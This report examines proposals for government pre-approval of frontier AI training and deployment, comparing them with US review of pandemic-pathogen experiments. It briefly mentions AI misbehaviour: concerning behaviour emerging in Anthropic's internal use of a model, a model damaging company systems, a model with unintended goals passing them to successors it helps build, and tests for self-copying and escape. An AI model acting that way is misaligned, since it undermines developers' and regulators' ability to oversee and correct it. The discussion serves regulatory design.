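# Proposals for government pre-approval of frontier AI training and deployment

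## What pre-approval means, and how dangerous experiments are reviewed

Pre-approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until a public authority approves it. Since 2023, legislators and scholars, most of them in the United States, have proposed such rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Some proposals would require a company to get approval before training such a model, some before releasing one, and some before working on one at all. Most of the proposals stalled, but in 2026 the US executive branch began to hold back releases without a licensing law, and bills requiring approval returned to Congress.

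The argument for pre-approval starts from the fact that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls this untenable where a model could do serious harm or be stolen. Belfield suggests that regulators could in time approve individual training runs, much as they approve certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Readers can check the comparison with biology because the US health department has published its procedure for reviewing such experiments and a short account of the results.

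### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, a company decides how much data and computing power to use, reserves the chips and runs its own checks, because training takes months and ties up a large share of its machines. In September 2024, Belfield thought only a few companies could carry out such a training run, and only once or twice a year.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of text and other data by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP, five times the GPT-4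 figure, as the emerging standard. Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists, whereas a company knows roughly how big a training run will be when it books the chips.

Pre-training produces a base model, and post-training turns it into something people can use. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers prepare further datasets, fine-tune the base model on them, align it (train it to behave as they intend) and check its safety before publishing it. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific review of AI risks. A threshold that counts only pre-training may therefore miss part of what makes a model dangerous, and a reviewer who has studied only the base model has not seen the version that will be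 released to the public.

Deployment means making a model available for use, and it often starts inside the company that built it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Internal deployment can be temporary or permanent (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). A rule that requires permission only at release would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

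Release to the public comes last. A company may run the model on its own computers and sell access, which it can later withdraw, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

A government could step in at any of these points. Earlier reviews can prevent more harm, but they have weaker evidence to go on. Before training, a reviewer can read the plan but has no model to test. During training, a reviewer can test the partly trained model, and Belfield would have independent evaluators do this as the run proceeds. Before internal use or release, the reviewer can test the trained model, but by then it exists and someone could steal it. If the results at the release stage were poor, regulators in Belfield's scheme could demand more tests, safeguards or post-training.

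### Telling the government, and asking it

People in this debate use several terms for government involvement interchangeably, but the terms differ in whether the developer has to wait for the government's answer.

Notification means telling the government about a plan or a result without waiting for a reply. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, after which they could go ahead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

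Registration puts a developer or a model on a government list, again without the developer having to ask permission. In practice, registrants often have to provide more than a name. US laboratories that possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and draw up safety and security plans, which inspectors review, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Similarly, the label on an AI bill may not show everything the bill requires.

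A licence is permission granted to a developer or for a model, and it can carry conditions and be withdrawn. A driving licence, for example, covers every journey but may require the driver to wear glasses, and a court can take it away. A permit covers one specified activity, such as building one house. In AI proposals, that activity is usually a single training run.

Approval is the decision to allow an activity, whatever document records it. Under the same US programme for listed pathogens, officials approve or deny each proposed "restricted experiment" and publish the number of approvals and denials each year, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

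Belfield imagines AI rules moving along this scale. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator would have to accept the safety case before the run could start. He expects the safety case to add little burden, since companies already assess risks when they plan a run. That seems right if companies only have to submit the document, but it is less convincing if they need approval, because much of the cost then comes from expensive chips standing idle while they wait for a reply.

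### One experiment under review

In experiment-level review, a reviewer examines a planned experiment before it starts and can refuse it or set conditions. Two studies published in 2012 led to the American version for pandemic pathogens. In these studies, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal model for human flu. In October 2014 the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, found 21 projects that contained such experiments.

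One project caught by the pause was called "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals". NIH's peer reviewers had judged it scientifically sound in 2013 and NIH had funded it, so the researchers had to spend the money on other work within the award. The project could be considered for funding again in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new review procedure and NIH ended the pause (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) sets out the procedure, usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

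The funding agency's staff first assess whether a project is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that probably spreads easily and uncontrollably among people and probably causes serious illness or death. An enhanced one has been made more transmissible or virulent. Viruses found in nature do not count, nor do enhancements that arise from surveillance or vaccine production. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that handles most of this work, a programme officer screens the proposals and a committee decides which to refer to the panel at HHS, which can review only the projects that agencies send it.

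With the proposal, the panel receives an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. HHS wanted people on the panel from science, laboratory safety, security, law, ethics and public health, among other fields. They apply eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
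4. No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. They expect to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion rules out making a hazardous pathogen that would teach researchers nothing about a real threat, though it can seem at first to require danger. If a project fails any of the eight criteria, the panel recommends against funding it. Otherwise the panel can accept the project as it stands, or on condition that the researchers change certain experiments or that they or the government add safeguards.

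The flu project was referred for review in 2018 and approved with changes. According to *Research Reviews*, a web page of ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the panel, the panel found no equally good and less risky way to answer the question and recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The funding agency wrote those changes into the terms of the award, released the money in 2019 and ended its support in August 2020.

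The panel reviewed four projects while the Framework was active. Besides this one, it accepted a project on the airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu, also with changes. For the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, ASPR reports that the panel found the pathogen-enhancing parts unacceptable as proposed, and the agency did not fund them. ASPR and GAO differ on what the panel found in the 2019 case, though by both accounts no federal money went to the enhancement. GAO wrote in 2023 that the panel had found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that involved no enhanced pathogens.

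Four is far fewer than the 21 projects that the earlier pause caught. Perhaps few scientists proposed such work. Some may also have dropped the risky part early, since the institute lets applicants change a project instead of having it sent to the panel. GAO gave a more worrying explanation. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", so nobody could be sure that agencies were referring everything they should. One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some and "certain" to others. NIH did not refer EcoHealth Alliance's grant for bat coronavirus research, reasoning that the viruses had not been shown to infect humans and the experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to people. It added a special condition to the award only after a progress report described hybrid viruses the researchers had built.

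A much larger gap was that the procedure also covered only applications for HHS money, so a privately funded laboratory could enhance a pathogen without any such review unless the pathogen was on the government's separate list. The White House science office (OSTP) had left that problem for later in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). Its officials told GAO they understood that most of this research was federally funded, but they could not say how much was private. After further policies in 2024 and 2025, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bans federal funding for the most dangerous work, but it still does not stop laboratories that take no federal money from doing it.

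This gap is the weakest point in the comparison with AI, because companies mostly train frontier models with private money and a condition on research grants would hardly affect them. A government would need a law that binds them directly, or something other than grants to withhold. Belfield proposes withholding advanced chips, so that only developers who submit to oversight could accumulate enough for a frontier training run.

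### Six questions for every proposal

The pathogen case suggests six questions to ask of any scheme for approving AI.

1. What does the reviewer examine? The HHS panel looked at one project, as described on paper. An AI regulator might examine a company, a planned run or a finished model.
2. When does the review happen? The panel gave its view before the money flowed. After that the funding agency watched over the work, although HHS officials said they might ask to hear about unexpected results.
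3. Who decides? The panel only advised, and the agency that wanted to fund the research had the last word. HHS kept the members' names confidential, partly because staff had received threats, and GAO could not tell whether the panel had the expertise it needed.
4. By what standard? A project had to meet all eight criteria, but none of them puts a number on acceptable risk, and HHS did not publish how the panel applied them.
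5. Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions? The panel could recommend either. Its advice had force because the agency could withhold the money or attach terms to it.
6. What happens if no answer comes? HHS set no deadline, and since the review came before funding, silence meant no money. The 2026 policy asks its new review body to answer within 90 days where practicable. An AI law could instead let a company go ahead once a deadline had passed, which would make it a much lighter law.

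### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks a US Senate panel for an agency that would license the most capable models.
- July 2023: Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss licensing alongside safety standards and reporting.
- July 2023: Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly propose a national registry of large models.
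- July 2023: China issues rules requiring a security assessment for generative AI services that could sway public opinion.
- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose licensing by an independent oversight body.
- February 2024: California legislators receive SB 1047, a bill with duties before training; the governor vetoes it in September.
- March 2024: India tells platforms to seek permission before offering under-tested models, then drops the demand within weeks.
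- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, publishes a model bill with permits for high-risk systems.
- April 2024: Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King publish a framework for overseeing frontier models; a bill follows in December.
- September 2024: Belfield sketches the path from notification to approval of single training runs.
- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill that would make federal testing a condition of deployment.
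- 2026: The US executive begins to hold back releases, and bills requiring approval return to Congress.

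## Three things a government could approve

A government could approve the company that builds frontier models, the training run it plans, or the finished model. This choice determines what a reviewer can read, how often a company must seek approval, and which dangers go unexamined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rules mostly agree on methods, such as risk assessment, but differ on what to govern.

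### The finished model

Approving a finished model is much like approving a drug, which a company can sell only after proper testing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this a deployment licence in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks.

Under such a scheme, the developer would file test results. These would show whether the model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, how reliably it does what its developer intends, and what outside testers found. The decision would cover that model and the way the company plans to release it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest four outcomes:

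- If testers find no severe risk, the company can release the model without special restrictions.
- If the results are inconclusive, it can release the model under closer monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it needs safeguards, such as checks on who its customers are.
- If the risks are severe and safeguards cannot contain them, it should keep the model locked away and consider deleting it.

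The licence would last as long as the developer kept to the safety standards. Because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, the paper recommends repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update.

The main advantage of this approach is that the reviewer can test the model itself, but it has to be the right version. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, mentions several snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Companies often use such unrestricted versions for their own research, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). A regulator could therefore approve the version for customers without testing the one that staff use.

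### Why release may be too late

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate if models could cause large-scale harm. Someone could steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and have crowdworkers test them, which makes it hard to say where development ends and deployment begins. And a company might never release a model widely, but use it to develop intellectual property to sell.

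The point about internal use has become much stronger since 2023. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and say some may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

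Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out, drawing on Anthropic's documents, that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during that monitored use. Anthropic later gave the model to a small number of partners. A deployment licence would not have applied to the decision to start internal use. However, a government reviewer with the same 24 hours might well have missed the same behaviour, so an earlier check would have to last longer or continue while staff used the model.

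Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest also licensing development. A licence could require a company to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. They compare this with US rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights and operate under restrictions. They would license only activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules cannot handle, and they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also suggest that governments help smaller firms with the costs.

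The paper briefly mentions that a government could license either the activity or the entity, without choosing between them. These two versions of a development licence would work quite differently, because security and incident registers concern the whole company, while a risk assessment before training concerns a single run.

### The planned run

To get a permit for a training run, the developer would file a plan giving the size of the run, the data and methods, the security arrangements, and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest basing such forecasts on experiments with small versions of the model, and letting training start only after the developer meets safety and security milestones. The permit would cover only that run and expire when it ended. The developer would have to apply again for the next run, and probably also if it changed the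 plan substantially.

This most resembles the review of a single pathogen experiment. It can also be combined with approval at release. In discussing regulatory models for AI, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear developers, for example, need permission both to build a reactor and to operate it.

Deciding which training runs need a permit is difficult. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that it makes little sense to base duties that apply before training on a system's capabilities, because these can emerge unpredictably during training. Proposals therefore usually rely on compute thresholds, which work fairly well for large pre-training runs. According to Caputo (2025), regulators can see which companies are gathering the necessary resources and can roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of the run. But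 Caputo also sees growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs is ending.

A run permit would also not cover runs below the threshold, or anything the company does with the model after training. The size of a run is itself open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers can count only the training that led directly to the final model, leaving out discarded branches, they can keep substantial parts of their work from oversight.

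### The company

One way around these problems is to regulate companies instead of individual models or training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes rules that apply to a company once it spends enough on frontier AI. Its sample text sets the threshold at $1 billion a year in research and development, counting either last year's spending or this year's planned spending. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators can follow it more easily.

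They argue, in part, that thresholds based on models miss too much. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which learned through trial and error to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Under a threshold based on dangerous behaviour, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for the behaviour.

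Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that are safe separately could also be dangerous together, for example if a capable model with little knowledge of pathogens worked with a weaker one that had a lot. They compare AI companies to banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They say drugs are different because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous.

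A government could license developers, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. The applicant would file its security measures, its risk management procedures and the names of the people responsible. The decision would cover everything the company does until the licence expired or the regulator withdrew it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not call for a licence. Their spending threshold could trigger anything from disclosure rules to supervision like that of nuclear plants, and they take no position on which.

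They consider two objections to their own idea. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the line. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with that trick, and that it would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well below the line. They admit they have no very good answer to that, though they think the firms at the frontier would still need special rules.

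Another objection is that a government can know a company is competent and still know little about whether its next run is hazardous. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law signed in December 2025, offers some evidence. It requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, which is a far lighter requirement than a licence. Kwon and Casper find that the register identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally or how capable those systems are. The Act also requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but regulators get only the company's account and cannot independently check it.

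Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report regularly on new capabilities, and report any major decision likely to bring a substantial capability gain or a serious risk, whatever the company calls it. That would fill much of the gap. But if the government could also forbid the decision, the company would in effect need a permit for each major step, and someone would again have to define a major step. The American rules for listed pathogens combine the two levels by requiring registration for laboratories and approval for restricted experiments.

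### One developer, counted three ways

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer does the following over two years, under a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

1. It carries out twenty small experiments of 10^24 FLOP each.
2. It pre-trains a large model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.
3. It completes a first round of post-training, with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its staff start using the model.
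4. It completes a second round of the same size and releases the model to the public.
5. It completes a third round of the same size and issues the result as an update.
6. It issues a second update that gives the model new tools, without any further training.

A two-year company licence requires one government decision. Run permits also require one if the government assesses each run separately, because only the pre-training run exceeds the threshold. If each round of post-training also needs a permit, there are four decisions, and if the experiments do too, there are 24. Approval of finished models requires one decision if it covers only the public release, three if it includes the updates, and four if it also includes internal use. A government that required all three kinds of permission would make three decisions in the lightest version and 29 in the heaviest.

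The heavy versions could be very slow. If each permit took 30 days and the developer had to apply for them one at a time, 24 permits would take 720 days, almost the whole two years. Approving the twenty experiments as one programme would cut the number of permits to five, but the regulator would then be less likely to notice an experiment that differed from the rest.

The table shows whether a reviewer would have a chance to spot five possible hazards before they did harm.

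| Hazard | Company licence | Run permit | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security lets someone steal the model before release | Yes, if inspectors check security | Yes, if the plan has to cover security | No |
| A small experiment reveals how to make models far more capable | Only if the company has to report it | Only if experiments need permits | No |
| The model damages company systems during internal use | Only if the company has to report on internal use | No | Only if internal use needs approval |
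| A dangerous skill appears in the second round of post-training | Only if the company has to report it | Only as a forecast, and only if post-training needs permits | Yes, before release |
| The tools in the second update make the model dangerous | Only if the company has to report the change | No, because there is no training | Only if updates need approval |

The company licence covers every hazard in the table, but it relies mostly on what the company reports. Run permits and model approvals give a reviewer specific evidence to examine, but they require more decisions and leave larger gaps between them.

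### Where one run ends and the next begins

The example assumes that everyone can tell one run from another. Suppose every run is half the size. Pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and needs no permit. The first round of post-training brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25, still below the threshold, and staff start using the model. The second round brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. If the regulator counts all of this as one run, the developer needs a permit when the run is mostly over and staff are already using the model. If the regulator counts each stage as a separate run, the developer never needs a permit.

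The growing importance of post-training makes this problem worse. When legislators first considered compute thresholds, pre-training took roughly 99 percent of the computation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent. Its effect can be larger than its share, since some newer training methods produce big gains with relatively little computation. Models can also do better without further training when they have more time to work on an answer.

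Models in internal use may not have clear versions either. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was big enough to report. The company may also have made several variants of it for different jobs. A permit system would have the same problem, because its rules would have to specify which of these small changes began a new run.

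Drawing the line is even harder when models help build their successors. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the threshold that largely automates the discovery of a more efficient design. The company then uses that design to train a new model with so little computation that it falls below the threshold. A regulator could require permission for the new model because of where its design came from, but would then have to decide how much credit belonged to human researchers and whether the next generation needed permission too. If the first model had goals its developer did not intend, it could also pass this fault on to the models it helped make, and a reviewer who saw only the plan for the new run might find nothing wrong.

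One response is to regulate that use of a model directly. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes one idea in it as a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period alone is not pre-approval, because nobody has to consent.

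Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wants to add the condition that a company make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building the next one. The public would in effect do some of the reviewing, and a company that judged a model too dangerous to release could not use it to build a better one.

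## Licensing the developer

In the spring of 2023, two witnesses spoke in favour of AI licensing before the US Senate. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and Sam Altman led OpenAI. They had different kinds of licensing in mind.

### What Matheny and Altman asked for

"I think we need a licensing regime," Matheny told a subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Anderljung and colleagues quote more of the remark, in which he wanted rules for the models companies were building, the computing power they used, and published models that others could misuse. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he worried most about AI that could help make cyber and biological weapons. He thought such a model would most likely be stolen from the United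 States or built with American technology.

His written statement was much milder. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations (a smaller unit than FLOP) and models with more than 100 billion parameters. This would require only notification, so a company could report its plans and carry on. The statement proposed licences only for chips. The government would restrict exports of the most advanced ones, but license harmless uses of chips that it could slow down remotely.

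Altman went further when he testified on 16 May to a Judiciary subcommittee led by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three rules they would make, and Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Altman's answer:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, for example to check whether they could copy themselves and escape.
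3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

"Any effort" could mean a company, a training run or a model. The plan combines a licence that the agency can withdraw with a test of each model, so it is stricter than a company licence alone.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, though the agency would have to move it as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He thought this would be more accurate but harder to do. He also said the licences were meant for models much more powerful than those of 2023.

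The other two witnesses disagreed about how much regulation was needed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a review like the one for new drugs, in which a developer makes a safety case before offering a model to, say, 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because he thought the industries that agencies regulate usually end up controlling them. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

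Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar call for licensing, according to the Brookings commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a hearing that Fortune (2025) describes as focused on winning the AI race against China.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Hawley nevertheless joined Senator Blumenthal in proposing licences. Blumenthal's office published their five-part framework, one part of which would give people the right to sue that Hawley had asked for. The licensing scheme is only five sentences long.

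Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The text uses the word "register" but also sets conditions for a licence, so the companies would need permission too. At a hearing that summer, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal had spoken of licensing "companies that are engaged in high risk AI development", which also suggests that the company would hold the licence.

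To get one, a company would have to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning control over the data it collects and trains on
- reporting of harmful incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body would also run a public database of models and incidents, and report on how AI was affecting jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, to stop them from favouring companies they had worked for or hoped to join.

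The framework uses GPT-4 as an example, not as a threshold, and does not specify whether a company could start training while waiting for its licence. A company would have to test its models, but the framework does not specify what results would be good enough or what should happen after a bad one. It also does not mention refusing or withdrawing a licence, although a licensing body would presumably have the power to do both.

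CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that before a government can license AI companies, it must define safety, responsibility and the harms it wants them to prevent. CSET suggested starting from a database of AI incidents. That would help with harms that have already happened, such as discrimination or fraud, but much less with harms that no model has yet caused. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an essay published in the newsletter Understanding AI the week of Altman's testimony, had already argued that the licensing idea was not ready for legislation.

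Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*, 2023). The framework he released with Hawley never became a licensing law. The bill they introduced in 2025 would instead require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

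### New York's licensing bill

The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023), which Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced in October 2023, sets out such a scheme in full. It got no further than committee, but returned in 2025 as the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*. The RAISE Act, which became law that year, requires registration instead of a licence.

Vanel's bill has no compute threshold and covers far more than frontier models. It defines a "high-risk" system as any software that does work traditionally requiring human intelligence and could significantly harm people's safety, finances, privacy or emotional wellbeing, among other things. The examples include credit scoring, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and psychological profiling for advertising. A small firm with a credit-scoring program would therefore need a licence.

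The procedure would work as follows:

1. The company applies to New York's Secretary of State, in writing and under oath, and pays a fee. It gives the names and addresses of its officers and of an ethics and risk board that it has to set up, and describes the system's known and planned uses.
2. An advisory council can recommend granting the licence or asking for changes. The council has 16 members, mostly state officials, with four from the AI industry. Its advice is not binding.
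3. The Secretary reviews the application and either issues the licence or refuses it.
4. The licence lasts until the company gives it up or the Secretary suspends or revokes it.
5. If the company develops another high-risk system, it applies for a supplemental licence in the same way.

The Secretary could refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not inspire public confidence that it would run the business honestly, fairly and efficiently. This test would suit the estate agents and barbers that New York's Department of State already licenses, but it is a strange one for AI systems because honest, experienced people can build a dangerous system. The bill also bans some systems outright, including weapons that no human can control, and the Secretary generally could not license those. But the bill's list of required application materials includes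 no test results, safety plan or risk assessment.

Most of the safety requirements would apply after the licence is granted. The ethics board, with at least five members, none of them directors or officers of the company, would report every year on all possible uses of the system, "whether likely or unlikely", and assess the risks of each. Nobody could list every possible use of a general-purpose model, though it might be feasible for a credit-scoring program. The company would also have to log every operation of the system, keep the logs for ten years and be able to shut the system down. The Secretary would periodically inspect the system's source code and could suspend a licence for up to 30 days without a hearing if there was a substantial risk to the public.

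A licensed company would need written consent before putting a modified or upgraded system into use, but the bill exempts "updates", which include any change meant to improve performance. It also defines every kind of change in terms of source code. Further training changes a model's weights but may not change its source code, so a company could argue that it needed no consent for the changes that matter most.

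### The case against licensing

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would benefit only the companies that already lead the field. In their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation, since only certain companies could build the most advanced models. They also argued that a government could not enforce the rule.

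Part of the problem is cost. Suppose a licence costs a company $5 million a year in staff, tests and audits. That is half a percent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. A university laboratory might give up research that requires a licence.

Large companies could also influence the rules, because few people outside them know enough to write the tests. Blumenthal warned at the May 2023 hearing that companies would "run circles" around an agency without scientific expertise. Kennedy had unintentionally illustrated the risk earlier in the hearing when he asked Altman, who had proposed the rules, whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people.

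Licensing depends on the developer having enough control over its model to report incidents or withdraw it. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither reliably once thousands of people have copies, so ordinary licence conditions could amount to a ban on publishing weights. The New York bill comes close to an explicit ban. Employees would commit a felony if they deliberately let a high-risk system's source code spread beyond control without the Secretary's written permission. If the code was public, the website hosting it would count as the operator and need the licence.

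Some supporters of licensing want it to restrict the publication of models. Matheny mentioned published models as one reason for a licensing regime. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone should be free to publish a model capable of serious harm, which changes to fees or paperwork will not resolve.

The claim that licensing is unenforceable is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it would shut out competitors, because a rule the government cannot enforce will not keep many people out. Both could be partly true if law-abiding small developers gave up while others ignored the law, but then licensing would harm competition less than the critics fear.

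### Thresholds, exemptions and published criteria

Altman favoured a high licensing threshold. He told senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. The narrow licence that Anderljung and colleagues favoured would have a similar effect. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or $1 billion a year in research spending, almost no university group would need a licence.

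A high threshold is a good reply to the argument about cost, but it has drawbacks. Brookings called licensing "especially insufficient" if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities, because smaller models can do harm too. A high threshold also does little for a new company trying to join the leaders, because it would have to get its first licence while its rivals already had theirs. A deadline for the regulator's decision would help such a company more.

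Exemptions for open-weight models are harder to get right. Exempting small ones makes sense, since they would fall below a sensible threshold anyway. Exempting all of them, however large, would exclude models that nobody can recall once the weights are published. A government could instead require a license for a powerful model whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights, and decide separately whether to allow publication.

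Published criteria would limit the regulator's freedom to favour companies it knows. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that any bill based on the framework must include specific criteria for which systems need a licence. It also recommended that a wide range of people help develop the criteria and that the oversight body adjust the thresholds over time. Small developers could then see in advance whether the law applied to them, which they could not do under the framework's single example or New York's sweeping definition. The criteria for granting a licence matter just as much, because a test of "general fitness" leaves the decision almost entirely to an official's discretion, while a published security standard lets an unknown applicant prove that it qualifies.

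With these changes, the objection about incumbents is much weaker against a licence for the few largest developers. It remains strong against the framework and the New York bill as written, because both cover many small companies and give little detail on who would qualify.

### A licence and the next training run

Suppose a licensed developer plans a training run ten times larger than its last one. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it could go ahead as long as it maintained its four programmes. An auditor might rate the testing programme excellent without seeing the plan for the run. Under the New York bill, the developer could train the new system but would need a supplemental licence before using it. The bill would require permission at the development stage only for autonomous weapons.

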